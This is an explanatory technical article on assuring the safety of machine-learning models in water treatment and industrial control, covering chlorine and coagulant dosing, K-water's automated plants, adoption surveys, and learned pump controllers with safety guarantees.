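# Safety assurance for machine learning in water utilities and industrial control systems

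## How a water plant is controlled and what it means to assure a learned part

Safety assurance for machine learning in industrial control means gathering evidence that a model fitted to data can safely help run physical equipment. Water utilities have begun trying such models to detect faults, set chemical doses and schedule pumps, and process plants use them for similar jobs. Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology. An OT error at a waterworks can affect everyone the plant supplies, often within hours, and most of them have no way to notice it.

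An engineer can read conventional control software, trace which sensor reading leads to which action and test each branch. A learned model gets its behaviour from its training data, so reading its code reveals very little about what it will do. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 survey of large US utilities, relays a warning by Walski that such models rely on the past to predict the future, while many situations that arise in a water system will never have appeared in the training data. How much that matters depends on what the model controls and what other safeguards keep its mistakes from affecting customers.

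### From the river to the storage tank

Most plants that treat river or lake water follow roughly the same sequence. At the intake, instruments track flow, temperature, pH and turbidity (cloudiness, measured by the light that particles scatter). Operators can change the pumping rate, draw from another depth, or shut the intake while a chemical spill or an algal bloom passes. If they keep pumping through a spill, the later stages may not be able to remove the chemicals.

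Clay, algae and microbes in raw water mostly carry a slight negative charge and repel one another, so they stay suspended. In coagulation, the plant adds a chemical, often alum (aluminium sulfate), that neutralises the charge. Slow stirring then lets the particles clump into flocs heavy enough to sink. The right dose depends on turbidity, temperature, pH and dissolved organic matter. Operators have traditionally found it with jar tests, in which they add different doses to a row of beakers and see which clears best. Too little alum leaves fine particles and microbes in the water. Too much lowers the pH, can also disrupt clumping, and may leave aluminium in the water.

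The flocs settle in large basins where the water moves slowly. Staff watch the turbidity of the outgoing water and the depth of sludge on the basin floor, and they can slow the flow or draw off sludge sooner. Floc that escapes the basin clogs the filters downstream.

Those filters, beds of sand and often anthracite, catch most of what remains. The plant measures turbidity after each filter and the pressure lost across the bed. It adjusts the filtering rate and the timing of backwashes, which flush the bed by running clean water backwards through it. US rules require filtered water at a conventional plant to stay at or below 0.3 turbidity units in 95% of each month's readings. Turbidity matters mainly as a stand-in for organisms that no instrument counts in real time, especially *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that survives ordinary chlorination. In 1993 the parasite passed through a filtration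 plant in Milwaukee and made an estimated 403,000 people ill.

Disinfection inactivates most of the bacteria and viruses that get past the filters. Engineers judge its strength by multiplying the chlorine concentration remaining in the water by the contact time, so 1 mg/L held for 30 minutes gives 30 mg·min/L. The value a plant needs depends on the target organism, the temperature and the pH. An underdose lets live pathogens through without changing how the water looks. An overdose forms more by-products as chlorine reacts with organic matter, and regulators limit some of these because they may cause cancer. A gross overdose can also injure people directly. US rules cap the annual average of residual chlorine in supplied water at 4 mg/L.

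Treated water then goes into storage tanks, where instruments measure the water level and remaining chlorine, and pumps and valves control filling and emptying. If a tank runs empty, the pipes it feeds lose pressure and can draw in contaminated groundwater through leaks. If water sits in a tank too long, the chlorine decays. A well-filled tank can supply customers for some hours while staff stop production and look for a fault.

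### One control loop, holding chlorine at a setpoint

Suppose a plant treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour and has a target, or setpoint, of 1.0 mg/L of chlorine at the outlet of its contact tank. The control loop's sensor, an analyser, measures the actual concentration. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and dosing equipment. Here it compares the measured concentration with the setpoint and changes the speed of the dosing pump.

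The PLC can do part of the calculation before the measured chlorine concentration changes. If reactions in the water use up about 0.8 mg/L, the pump has to add 1.8 mg/L, or 1.8 grams per cubic metre. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, that is 900 grams of chlorine an hour. When the flow doubles, the PLC can double the feed immediately, without waiting for the concentration to fall.

The remainder is correction. The PLC takes the error *e*, meaning the setpoint minus the reading, and commonly adjusts the dose by

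correction = *K*ₚ · *e* + *K*ᵢ · ∫ *e* d*t*

The term with *K*ₚ responds to the current gap. The integral adds up gaps over time, so even a small shortfall eventually changes the pump rate if it persists. Engineers choose the two constants to allow for the delay between a change at the pump and its effect at the analyser, which may be many minutes. A loop that corrects too hard will keep raising the chlorine dose before the earlier increase has reached the analyser, then cut the dose too far.

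All of this depends on the reading. If dirt on the analyser makes it read 0.4 mg/L low, the PLC will settle with 1.0 mg/L on the display and 1.4 mg/L in the water, and the loop will look normal to an operator watching the screen. Engineers call this difference between the reported and true values a sensor fault. Replacing the formula with a learned model does not remove the problem, because the model uses the same reading.

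### Where the equipment sits, and where AI already appears

Operators monitor and control many PLCs at once through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* cites a 2020 figure that 93% of North American water utilities have one. SCADA executes operations that people have programmed in advance, whereas AI, according to the same survey, can run on top of SCADA and recommend new operations as conditions change.

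The Purdue model is the usual way to describe these layers, from the equipment that touches the water up to the office network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) use it in their 2025 guidance on AI in OT, written with seven partner agencies. The table lists the guidance's examples beside the matching parts of a water plant.

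| Purdue level | In a water plant | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine analysers, flow meters, dosing pumps, valves | Readings supply data for training models or for identifying large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
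| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past plant readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, billing, company-wide analysis | AI agents and language models for workflows; analysis of plant and office data together, including threat detection |

Predictive models dominate Levels 0 to 3 in this scheme, while large language models are mostly used at Levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the plant. Nearly all the examples monitor or advise. But a level describes where software runs, which is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A model on a company server that sends new chlorine setpoints to a PLC can do more harm than a model inside the PLC that only lights a warning lamp.

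### Four roles for a learned part

For safety, it is more useful to ask what the model's output does. It may raise an alarm, advise an operator, determine a setpoint, or drive equipment directly.

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when plant data depart from the pattern it has learned as normal. It does not control equipment, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-related information whenever the AI fails to detect it. A missed fault can therefore leave the plant worse off than having no detector, even though in principle it should not. False alarms distract people and cause needless shutdowns, and the agencies advise comparing their rate with the rate of true alarms. For example, a detector that checks the plant once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it wrongly raises an alarm on one check in a thousand, it produces about 526 false alarms. If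 the plant has five real faults that year and the detector catches them all, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

Most published research on detectors does little to help predict that ratio for a working utility. *Cybersecurity in Water Distribution Networks* (Habib, Jurcut and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of AI-based detection, ten of which were reviews. Most of the data came from simulated networks and laboratory testbeds. Only three studies used SCADA data from real utilities, and few measured any effect on water service.

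When a model advises, its errors affect the water only if an operator acts on them. Operators already decide every day which pumps to run, how much alum to add and how high to fill a tank, so a recommendation fits easily into their work. Vendors like this arrangement. In a 2026 interview, *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI. They're setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards), Austin Alexander, an AI executive at the water technology company Xylem, says, "AI recommends. Humans decide. Always." This protects the plant only if the operator has the time and some independent information with which to disagree. An operator who has accepted five hundred good recommendations in a row and no longer runs jar tests is unlikely to catch a bad one. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the loss of manual skills among the risks for the same reason.

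A model that chooses a setpoint changes the target of the ordinary control loop, and the PLC will hold a wrong target as steadily as a right one. Many plants have alarms that sound when a reading strays from its setpoint, but these stay silent if the setpoint itself is wrong. Only a fixed limit or an independent measurement of the result will reveal the error, so it can persist for hours and affect a great deal of water. Engineers can limit the error quite simply by having the PLC reject any target outside a permitted range. Errors inside the range remain possible, but their maximum size is known.

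A model that drives equipment directly removes the conventional control loop and sets the pump speed or valve position itself, so an error can take effect in seconds. The pattern of its commands can do harm as well as their average, because a pump that starts and stops too often wears out and a valve that shuts too fast can send a damaging pressure wave down a pipe. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with "active" systems, which influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. An output can also be wrong because it arrives late, and the agencies note that AI may fail to meet the timing requirements of OT.

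The risk depends on the equipment as well as the model's role. Directly controlling a mixer in a raw-water reservoir may be less risky than giving advice about chlorine. But for a given piece of equipment, each step from alarm to direct control leaves less time or fewer chances for something else to intervene, so the evidence supporting the model must be stronger.

### Hazards, protection and security

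In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. At the chlorine stage, one hazard is heavily overdosed water leaving the works, and another is water leaving with no chlorine. A safe state is a condition of the process in which the harm cannot occur. Stopping the dosing pump ends the overdose, but if water keeps flowing, it will soon leave with no chlorine. The safe state therefore has to include closing the outlet, and it lasts only until the water already in the storage tank runs out.

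A safety function is an action that brings the process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For the overdose, it could be stopping the pump and closing the outlet valve whenever chlorine passes a fixed limit. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels for how reliably such a function must work.

A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the hazard even if the other safeguards fail. A high-chlorine trip with its own analyser qualifies, and a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount at normal flow might too. If the trip reads the same analyser as the control loop, neither safeguard works when that analyser fouls. The same need for independence applies when a utility uses one learned model to choose the dose and another, trained on the same data, to check it.

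Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly when needed. The automatic trip contributes to functional safety, for example, while a wall around the chlorine store contributes to safety more generally. Security is the protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, use, disruption or change. CISA and ASD's ACSC divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and throughout their guidance they use "safety" on its own to mean only functional safety.

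Safety and security can differ widely, even at one small works. Suppose its network is sealed, every user is authorised and nobody has altered the code. If the chlorine analyser fouls and reads low, the control loop overdoses the town's water, so the system is secure but unsafe. Now suppose staff clean the analyser, add an independent trip and run the works for years without harming anyone, but a contractor leaves the operator's screen open to the internet. The plant is safe in normal running but insecure, and its safety now depends on no outsider tampering with it. A learned model adds to both problems. It can go wrong with no intruder present, through model drift, which is the loss of accuracy as the plant or its water departs from the training data. It also adds data and software that an intruder could corrupt.

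A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A case for a model that advises on alum doses at one river plant would not cover the same model when it sets chlorine doses at another, because both the use and the setting have changed.

### How widely utilities use AI

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* reports that 9% of EU enterprises in the combined electricity, gas, steam, air conditioning and water supply group used AI in 2021. Across all sectors, the share rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, which cites later Eurostat data. It is unclear how much of that growth happened at waterworks.

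*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* gives the most direct count of operational use. It listed 493 US systems serving at least 100,000 people, contacted 366 and received 49 valid answers. Twelve utilities, or 24%, had used AI in some form. Nine of them reported using it in treatment or distribution: two in treatment, five in distribution and two in both. All the uses were experimental, manual or partial, and no utility reported a fully integrated, continuing application. Of the 37 utilities that had not used AI, 25 planned to do so within five years or thought they might.

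With so few answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, and the 13% response rate could add bias that the formula doesn't measure. The result also depends on what counts as AI. Some respondents may have overlooked AI already embedded in their equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC count even ladder logic, the decades-old style of programming PLCs, among AI systems that do not learn. By that definition, nearly every automated plant uses AI.

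Newer surveys are larger but cover other topics. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the main professional body for the field in North America, received 2,171 responses from drinking-water and wastewater professionals in a late 2025 survey. In AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026), 56% expected at least some positive effect from generative AI, and 49% said they had no policy governing AI use. Neither figure measures adoption. The engineering company Black & Veatch, which sells services in this market, surveyed more than 600 people in the US water industry in 2026 and found that their average rating for expertise in data science and AI was 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 5. About 70% said they collected enough data, but only 19% said they also used it effectively. This is a serious handicap for learned control, because the same records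 have to supply both the training data and much of the evidence for trusting the result.

WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a smaller survey of 100 professionals, called AI adoption "almost nonexistent" in the management of pipes, pumps and other assets. Vendors report more activity. Alexander and Edwards report that the market research firm Bluefield Research, where Edwards is a research director, documented 107 AI initiatives led by utilities across five world regions in 2025. Their examples include a billing chatbot at DC Water and pilots at Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which has tried generative AI for optimising power use and chemical dosing at wastewater plants. A count of initiatives doesn't show what share of utilities use AI, and it gives a chatbot the same weight as a dosing system. Of these sources, only the 2023 survey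 asked how far utilities had integrated AI into running their systems, and its researchers finished their work before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

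## Chemical dosing by machine learning at K-water's treatment plants in South Korea

K-water, the state-owned corporation that supplies cities across South Korea, has installed a system at 43 treatment plants in which machine-learning models calculate chemical doses and send them directly to the dosing equipment. This goes much further than the large US utilities in the 2023 survey, none of which had built AI fully into daily operation. The best-documented part of K-water's system calculates the coagulant dose.

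### How operators choose a dose

Korean plants often use polyaluminium chloride or a similar compound as their coagulant instead of alum, but the right dose still changes with the river water. Before the new system, K-water's staff ran jar tests, consulted a lookup table and set the injection rate by hand, as Jeong describes in *A Study on the Introduction of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2020). 이, 신 and colleagues (2015) print part of such a table. For water of a given pH and alkalinity (its capacity to neutralise acid), it lists alum doses of 18 mg/L at a turbidity of 5 nephelometric turbidity units (NTU), 20 mg/L at 8 NTU and 23 mg/L at 10 NTU.

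Turbidity accounted for 79% of the variation in operators' doses in Jeong's records from the Unmun plant, which run from January 2017 to May 2018. The rest came from other properties of the water and from the operators' judgement. Setting doses this way is slow. In *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a slide presentation for the company, Shin (2025) says staff needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. Operators see the full effect of a new dose only after the floc has settled, which usually takes hours.

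*A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators often overestimate the coagulant dose to be sure of meeting the standards. Too low a dose leaves particles that overload the filters and can shield microbes from chlorine, whereas a moderate excess mostly costs money and produces more sludge. Only a large excess stops the particles from clumping, by giving them a positive charge. A model that uses less coagulant than the operators did may therefore be reducing either waste or their margin for error.

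### From raw water to injection

K-water's system begins with four live measurements of the raw water: turbidity, pH, temperature and electrical conductivity, a rough gauge of dissolved salts. According to a K-water lecture in Korean, *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, engineers started with 26 candidates from the Hwaseong plant, south of Seoul, and from other sites on the same supply. They dropped some for lack of data and others because they duplicated a reading at Hwaseong. The dropped candidates included counts of *Synedra*, an alga that clogs filters. Staff shared those counts over a messaging app, but the model needed a value every minute. The engineers then compared the doses that different combinations of inputs produced, and settled on the four after discussions with working staff.

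Software removes spikes from the readings and smooths them over a short window. This keeps the pump from reacting to noise, but a window long enough to remove a false spike will also filter out the first minutes of a real surge.

Next, the system sorts the water into one of ten types by clustering, a method that groups past readings by similarity. Shin names four of them: normal water, high turbidity, heavy rainfall and excessive algae. Each of the ten types has its own model. The coagulant models are linear or non-linear regressions, which are formulas, fitted to past records, that calculate a dose from the measurements. Training uses one to three years of plant data.

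The dosing equipment then injects the predicted amount automatically. The system keeps monitoring water quality and corrects the dose by feedback, recalculating every one to five minutes. Frequent recalculation helps it react to the incoming water but does not shorten the wait for settled water, a delay that *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing* (2025) describes as a central difficulty of the process. The plant therefore depends almost entirely on the prediction for the first hours of a storm.

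*정수처리공정에서의 빅데이터와활용방안* (형, 2024), a lecture on big data in water treatment by a K-water researcher, measures the models' accuracy by R², the share of the variation in past doses that a model reproduces. On test records, R² was 0.98 for one coagulant and 0.99 for another, and it ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 for individual water types. These scores show that the models closely match the operators' doses, which may themselves have been too high or too low. A model that closely imitates the operators also changes coagulant use very little. For about four months of past operation, one model calculated doses totaling 383,919 kg, 0.6% less than the 386,300 kg the plant had used.

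### Models for the rest of the plant

Shin lists eight processes under automatic control, including coagulant dosing. The table shows the other seven, with the two kinds of filter on one row.

| Process | What the models predict or determine | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Valve opening and the level in the treated-water tank | Inlet valves |
| Mixing and flocculation | Stirring speed for each basin | Flocculator motors |
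| Disinfection | Time spent in the settling basin; chlorine lost to evaporation | Chlorine dose |
| Sedimentation | Amount of sludge | Timetable of the sludge collectors |
| Sand and carbon filtration | Number of filters needed; water level in each | Timetable of the filters |
| Ozone treatment | Ozone remaining in the water | Ozone dose |

The methods include random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar past cases. Separate software schedules pumps, monitors motors for unusual vibration and searches camera footage for leaks, fires and falls.

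A wrong answer matters far more in some rows than in others: a sludge collector that runs too often wastes a little electricity, but a bad chlorine dose can reach customers. The K-water lecture gives the final chlorine dose as an example of a task that ordinary feedback already handles, by holding chlorine at 0.8 mg/L in the treated-water tank. Neither Shin nor the lecture explains how dosing is divided between the disinfection model and that feedback loop.

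### From one plant to 43

K-water first applied automatic coagulant dosing at Hwaseong, in a project that cost $0.42 million and cut chemical use by 4%. A pilot covering the whole plant, which can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, then ran from January 2021 to April 2022 and cost $2.73 million. The expansion to 43 plants cost another $31.9 million and finished in 2024. The government paid 30% of the combined cost.

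Shin's slides give three totals for the yearly savings: $6.79 million, $6.76 million and $6.65 million. The first is the best to use because it is the only one with a breakdown. Of that total, $3.15 million comes from cheaper inspection, $1.94 million from chemicals and disinfection, $1.44 million from electricity and $0.25 million from accident prevention. Chemicals therefore account for less than a third of the savings. At $6.79 million a year, the system would repay its cost in about five years.

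The chemical savings are hard to reconcile. According to the K-water lecture, the 4% cut at Hwaseong was worth about 10 million won a year, or roughly $7,000. The $1.94 million saving across the 43 plants averages about $45,000 per plant, even though Hwaseong is a large one. Savings on disinfectant may explain part of the gap. The Blue Dot Network, an infrastructure scheme that certified the plant in late 2025, reports a 14% chemical reduction in its case study *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, but gives no baseline or period. The case study also describes the savings across the 43 plants as projected, although the expansion had been complete for a year.

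### KICT's trial and the question of where turbidity was measured

A second Korean system has undergone a better-defined test. In December 2025 the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT), a government research institute, announced the results of a 12-week trial. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that seven models predict the coagulant dose at one-hour intervals, and that the system tests each dose in a digital twin, a simulation of the treatment plant, before it reaches the pump. Chemical use fell by an average of 6.88%, turbidity stayed at or below 1 NTU, and a Korean certification body issued a performance certificate.

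K-water has not described checking each dose against a simulation before injection, though it has built a digital twin of its Hwaseong plant to support operators' decisions. Such a check can catch a predicted dose that makes no sense for the water being treated. Its value in a storm depends on how well the simulation represents storms, and a digital twin fitted to the same records as the dosing models would tend to be unreliable in the same conditions.

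The trial's headline turbidity result, "1 NTU or less", almost certainly describes settled water on its way to the filters, so it gives no direct information about the water that customers drank. KICT did not say in its announcement where in the plant turbidity was measured, but filtered water is normally far clearer than 1 NTU. In one filter run that 형 analysed, it averaged 0.058 NTU and peaked at 0.127 NTU. KICT's researchers also measured settled water in a related pilot-plant study (오, 안 and colleagues, *기계학습 기반 응집제 주입농도 예측모델의 파일럿 규모 혼화⋅응집⋅침전 공정 적용성 평가*). For settled water, 1 NTU is unremarkable, and K-water aims for 0.5 NTU. South Korea's limit for tap water is also 0.5 NTU, so a result of "1 NTU or less" would not establish that finished water was legal.

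The pilot study shows the trade-off between dose and turbidity more clearly. It also used seven models, ranging from simple regressions to neural networks, and at each step took the dose from the model with the lowest error. The average dose was 7.03 mg/L in the pilot, 34.1% lower than the 10.67 mg/L at the full-size plant. Settled water averaged 0.33 NTU in the pilot and 0.26 NTU at the plant. 오 and colleagues call these levels similar, and most readings stayed below 0.5 NTU. But the pilot's settled water was about a quarter more turbid, and the study covers only mixing, flocculation and settling, so it doesn't show how the extra turbidity would affect a filter over several months.

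One of the pilot's inputs was the dose from 24 hours earlier. When operators choose the doses, that input reflects their experience. Once a model runs the pump, the input becomes the model's own past output, so an error can carry over from one day to the next.

Daejeon, a city of about 1.4 million people, has a third system. Its Wolpyeong plant began full automatic coagulant dosing in May 2025, with inputs that include turbidity, pH and temperature. Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reports the city's forecast at launch that it would use about 5% less coagulant.

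### Storms and algal blooms

Raw water is fairly easy to treat on most days, so plant records contain mostly easy cases. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2025), by researchers at KICT, analyses a year of hourly data from a Korean plant. Monthly average turbidity in 2020 was below 15 NTU except in August, when it reached 32 NTU. The highest reading was exactly 100.0 NTU in both August and October, which suggests that turbidity exceeded the analyser's upper limit. If so, a model trained on these readings cannot learn to distinguish 100 NTU from 300 NTU.

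The researchers first fitted a simple linear formula. Its average error was 8.6%, but errors were markedly larger when turbidity exceeded 30 NTU or the water was colder than 10°C. The coefficients help to explain this. The previous day's dose outweighs every other input, so the formula does well when conditions change little from one day to the next. A rise of 100 NTU by itself adds only about 0.09 to the predicted dose, in the study's units, which is less than the formula's typical error of 0.17.

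The researchers also tried a more flexible formula, adding powers and products of the six inputs until it had 8,007 terms for 8,303 hourly records. It matched the training data closely, but its average error on later data exceeded 100%, which would have meant badly wrong doses in a working plant. Lasso, a fitting method that sets unhelpful terms to zero, removed the instability and reduced the overall error to 7%. The test data covered roughly the last quarter of the year, including some autumn storms. Because the muddy August was in the training data, the test did not show how the model would perform in such a month if it had not trained on one.

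The number of days with turbid water at a plant also varies from year to year. One plant had 124 days above 6.6 NTU in 2014 and only 21 in 2015. K-water's models are trained on one to three years of records, so how many examples of turbid water a model learns from depends heavily on which years of data its engineers had.

Sorting the water into ten types should help somewhat, since storm records are no longer pooled with thousands of ordinary hours that outweigh them. But the model for the rarest type is then fitted to the fewest records. Common clustering methods also assign every reading to a type, even a reading that resembles none of them. None of the four inputs measures algae, so the system has to detect a bloom from side effects, such as the rise in pH when algae take up carbon dioxide.

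Average savings don't show any of this. Suppose a model saves 4% over a year but supplies only 60% of the coagulant the water needs on one storm day. That underdose increases the annual saving by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Filters give a plant some protection from a bad coagulant dose, and staff can see turbidity rising before much of the water leaves the works, so trying a learned model is less risky with coagulant than with chlorine. The protection is weakest in a storm, when the filters are already carrying a heavy load and the river is likely to contain more pathogens. Operators also make mistakes in difficult conditions. Before the 1993 Milwaukee outbreak, staff struggled with rising turbidity while using a coagulant that the plant had adopted only months earlier. A model is best judged against experienced operators on the same difficult days.

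Tokyo's waterworks bureau has published a little of that evidence. At its Misono plant, a neural network predicts the coagulant dose up to two hours ahead and shows it to less experienced staff, along with records from similar days. When rain pushed turbidity up to 63 on the Japanese scale in September 2022, the model's doses differed little from those that veteran operators entered. *薬品注入管理におけるAIの活用について教えてください* (水道技術ジャーナル, 2024) warns that accuracy may vary during sudden surges, which are rare in the training data and are when veterans' skill matters most. This weakness matters more at K-water, where the system injects the dose itself, than at Misono, where a person still decides.

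### What K-water has not published

Accounts conflict on whether operators at Hwaseong take over from the AI in a crisis. According to the K-water lecture, operators use the AI selectively and step in when necessary. Delegates from other Asian utilities visited in October 2024 and had the impression that people were minimally involved in the calculated doses, according to their network's newsletter, A1-HRD (2025). They also noted 25 employees, working in teams of four. Blue Dot Network says that the system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". If the lecture is right, experienced staff are an important safeguard in a storm, but Blue Dot Network's account implies that the plant has given up that safeguard.

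K-water has not published the operating records that could settle the matter. There are no public figures for how often operators override the dose, or for how the model and the operators compared when they did. K-water has also not stated the upper and lower limits on the dose, what makes the system hand back control, or what it does when an analyser fails. Such safeguards are more explicit in other designs. The 2025 hybrid study, for example, combines its learned predictor with a rule-based expert system.

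K-water has not reported any failures. This is weak evidence of safety, because without a log an outsider cannot tell a system that has never gone wrong from one whose mistakes operators caught in time. There is no published independent audit of water quality under automatic dosing. Shin mentions a 2024 performance evaluation of five processes with outside AI experts but gives no results. Blue Dot Network's case study contains no turbidity data. The missing information is basic material for a safety case, and K-water presumably has much of it after several years of operation.

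### A planned international standard

K-water is also leading work on ISO 25288, an international standard for plants like its own. AWWA has backed the effort since 2024 (The Korea Times, 2024), and Shin gives 2027 as the target for completion. DIN's *Guideline for smart drinking water service management integrating AI technology* (2026) lists the standard as a draft in July 2026. National standards bodies comment and vote on a draft at this stage, and a final version normally follows. Blue Dot Network therefore overstates the standard's progress when it says it has reached the final approval stage.

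The document is a guideline, so it would recommend practices without requiring utilities to follow them. BSI, the British standards body, has published a very broad scope under the same title. It covers the design, construction, operation and maintenance of treatment plants and supply networks, as well as customer interaction. It includes data governance, security and performance evaluation but does not mention manual override or safe shutdown, although the full text may deal with them under operation.

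Utilities are buying the technology before the standard exists. In October 2026 K-water signed a contract to supply its system to a plant in Hanoi, its second in Vietnam after one in Ho Chi Minh City (주, *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*, 2026). A model trained on Korean rivers will be of little use in the Red River delta during the monsoon, so the new plant will need its own records of days when the water was hard to treat.

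## Learned control of pumps, distillation columns and cooling plant

K-water's coagulant models learn to reproduce doses that operators chose in the past. Other learned controllers search for actions that operators may never have tried, to use less electricity, steam or chemicals. These controllers can save more than a model that imitates operators, but they can also fail in more ways. Engineers often add a supervisor, a simpler component that checks the learned controller's output and replaces any output that would break a limit. Pump scheduling is a good example of how much a supervisor can guarantee, because one short equation describes the physics of a storage tank.

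### Model predictive control

Model predictive control, which oil refineries adopted in the 1970s, is the established way to optimise a plant within limits. The controller uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of different sequences of commands. It chooses the best sequence that stays within the limits, carries out only the first command, then measures the plant again and makes a new plan.

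For a pump that fills a tank, let *x*ₖ be the volume of water in the tank at hour *k*, *u*ₖ the volume pumped in during that hour, *ŵ*ₖ the forecast demand and *p*ₖ the cost of pumping one cubic metre. Looking *N* hours ahead, the controller chooses *u*ₖ to *u*ₖ₊ₙ₋₁ to minimise

Σ *p*ₖ₊ᵢ · *u*ₖ₊ᵢ, summed over *i* = 0, …, *N* − 1

subject to these conditions:

- *x*ₖ₊ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ₖ₊ᵢ + *u*ₖ₊ᵢ − *ŵ*ₖ₊ᵢ (the model of the tank)
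- *x*min ≤ *x*ₖ₊ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *x*max (the lower and upper levels)
- 0 ≤ *u*ₖ₊ᵢ ≤ *u*max (what the pump can deliver)
- *x*ₖ₊ₙ ≥ *x*end (enough water left when the plan ends)

Without the last condition, the cheapest plan would often be to run the tank down and leave the next shift to refill it.

Suppose a tank holds 40 m³ of water, its upper limit is 60 m³, the pump can deliver 20 m³ an hour and the forecast demand is 10 m³ an hour. Electricity is cheap for the first two hours and expensive for the next two, and the tank must hold at least 40 m³ at the end. The cheapest plan is to pump 20 m³ in each of the first two hours and then switch off. The level rises to 50 and then 60 m³, and falls back to 40 m³ over the last two hours. The controller carries out the first hour of this plan and then makes a new one. If customers draw only 6 m³ in that hour, the level reaches 54 m³ instead of 50, and the new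 plan cuts the second hour's pumping to 16 m³ to stay within the limit.

An engineer can read the limits in a model predictive controller, which rejects any plan that it predicts will break them. The actual water level can still go outside those limits if the model or the demand forecast, which often comes from machine learning, is wrong.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by acting and receiving a score. In state *s*ₜ it takes an action *a*ₜ and gets a number *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the expected total

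E [ Σ γᵗ · *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

where γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The controller needs no explicit model of the plant, and once trained it can choose an action almost instantly.

The designer has to put their goals, including the safety limits, into the reward. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for a utility's network of six reservoirs and six pump and valve stations. Every 15 minutes, each reservoir earned one point if its level was within limits and lost one if it was not. That score counted for 70% of the reward and energy cost for 30%. A reservoir lost one point whether it was just below its limit or empty. Breaking a limit only lowered the reward, whereas model predictive control rules out any plan that would break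 one.

A learner can discover that an action is bad only by trying it or something like it. In a simulator, a tank can run dry thousands of times without harming anyone. On a live network, one such trial could cut off customers or leave a fire brigade without water. Trials on a real plant are also slow, because the effect of an action may take hours to appear and every trial has to be run on the same customers.

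Patel and colleagues avoided this by training on a simulator, which was itself a model learned from 2019 to 2023 records. In 330 test cases drawn from the network's history, the operators' schedules broke level limits 9,493 times. A policy trained only to respect the limits broke them 661 times but cost 1.1% more. One trained to account for energy as well broke them 1,192 times and saved 0.2%. The comparison is between simulated levels for the policies and recorded levels from the real network, so errors in the simulator could make the policies look better than they are. Even so, the saving almost vanished once the limits had priority.

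The policy also changed pump settings too often. When the researchers allowed a change only every two hours, its reduction in violations fell from 80% to 60% in a separate set of 40 cases. Their final design starts with what operators did in the most similar past conditions, and switches to the learned policy when the simulation predicts that repeating those actions would break a limit. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a learned controller has a conventional backup.

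### LAOC: a learned policy tied to a trusted controller

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LAOC, a method for controlling pumps that fill a tank. LAOC pairs a learned policy with a "control prior", an existing controller that the operator already trusts, and limits how much riskier the pair can be than the prior alone. The paper proves that this limit holds however badly the learned policy behaves, which is a stronger assurance than a good test score.

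Risk has a specific meaning here. In each hour *h* it is

*r*ₕ = γ_w · (*x*ₕ − *x̄*)² + γ_b · (η · *u*ₕ)²

where *x̄* is the preferred volume in the tank and η is the energy needed to pump a cubic metre. The first term grows as the level strays from the preferred one and the second as the pump draws more power. The two weights γ_w and γ_b set their relative importance. Adding up the hours so far gives a total *R*ₕ for LAOC and *R*ₕ† for the prior, had the prior been in charge from the start. The guarantee is that

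*R*ₕ ≤ (1 + λ) · *R*ₕ†

at every hour and for any pattern of demand. The operator chooses λ. At 0.4, LAOC may accumulate at most 40% more risk than the prior would have.

Averaging the two controllers' commands can't provide this, because a bad enough learned command makes any average that includes it bad too. Checking the inequality each hour before acting also fails, because the learned policy might use up the whole allowance while moving the tank to a level from which every possible next action breaks the inequality.

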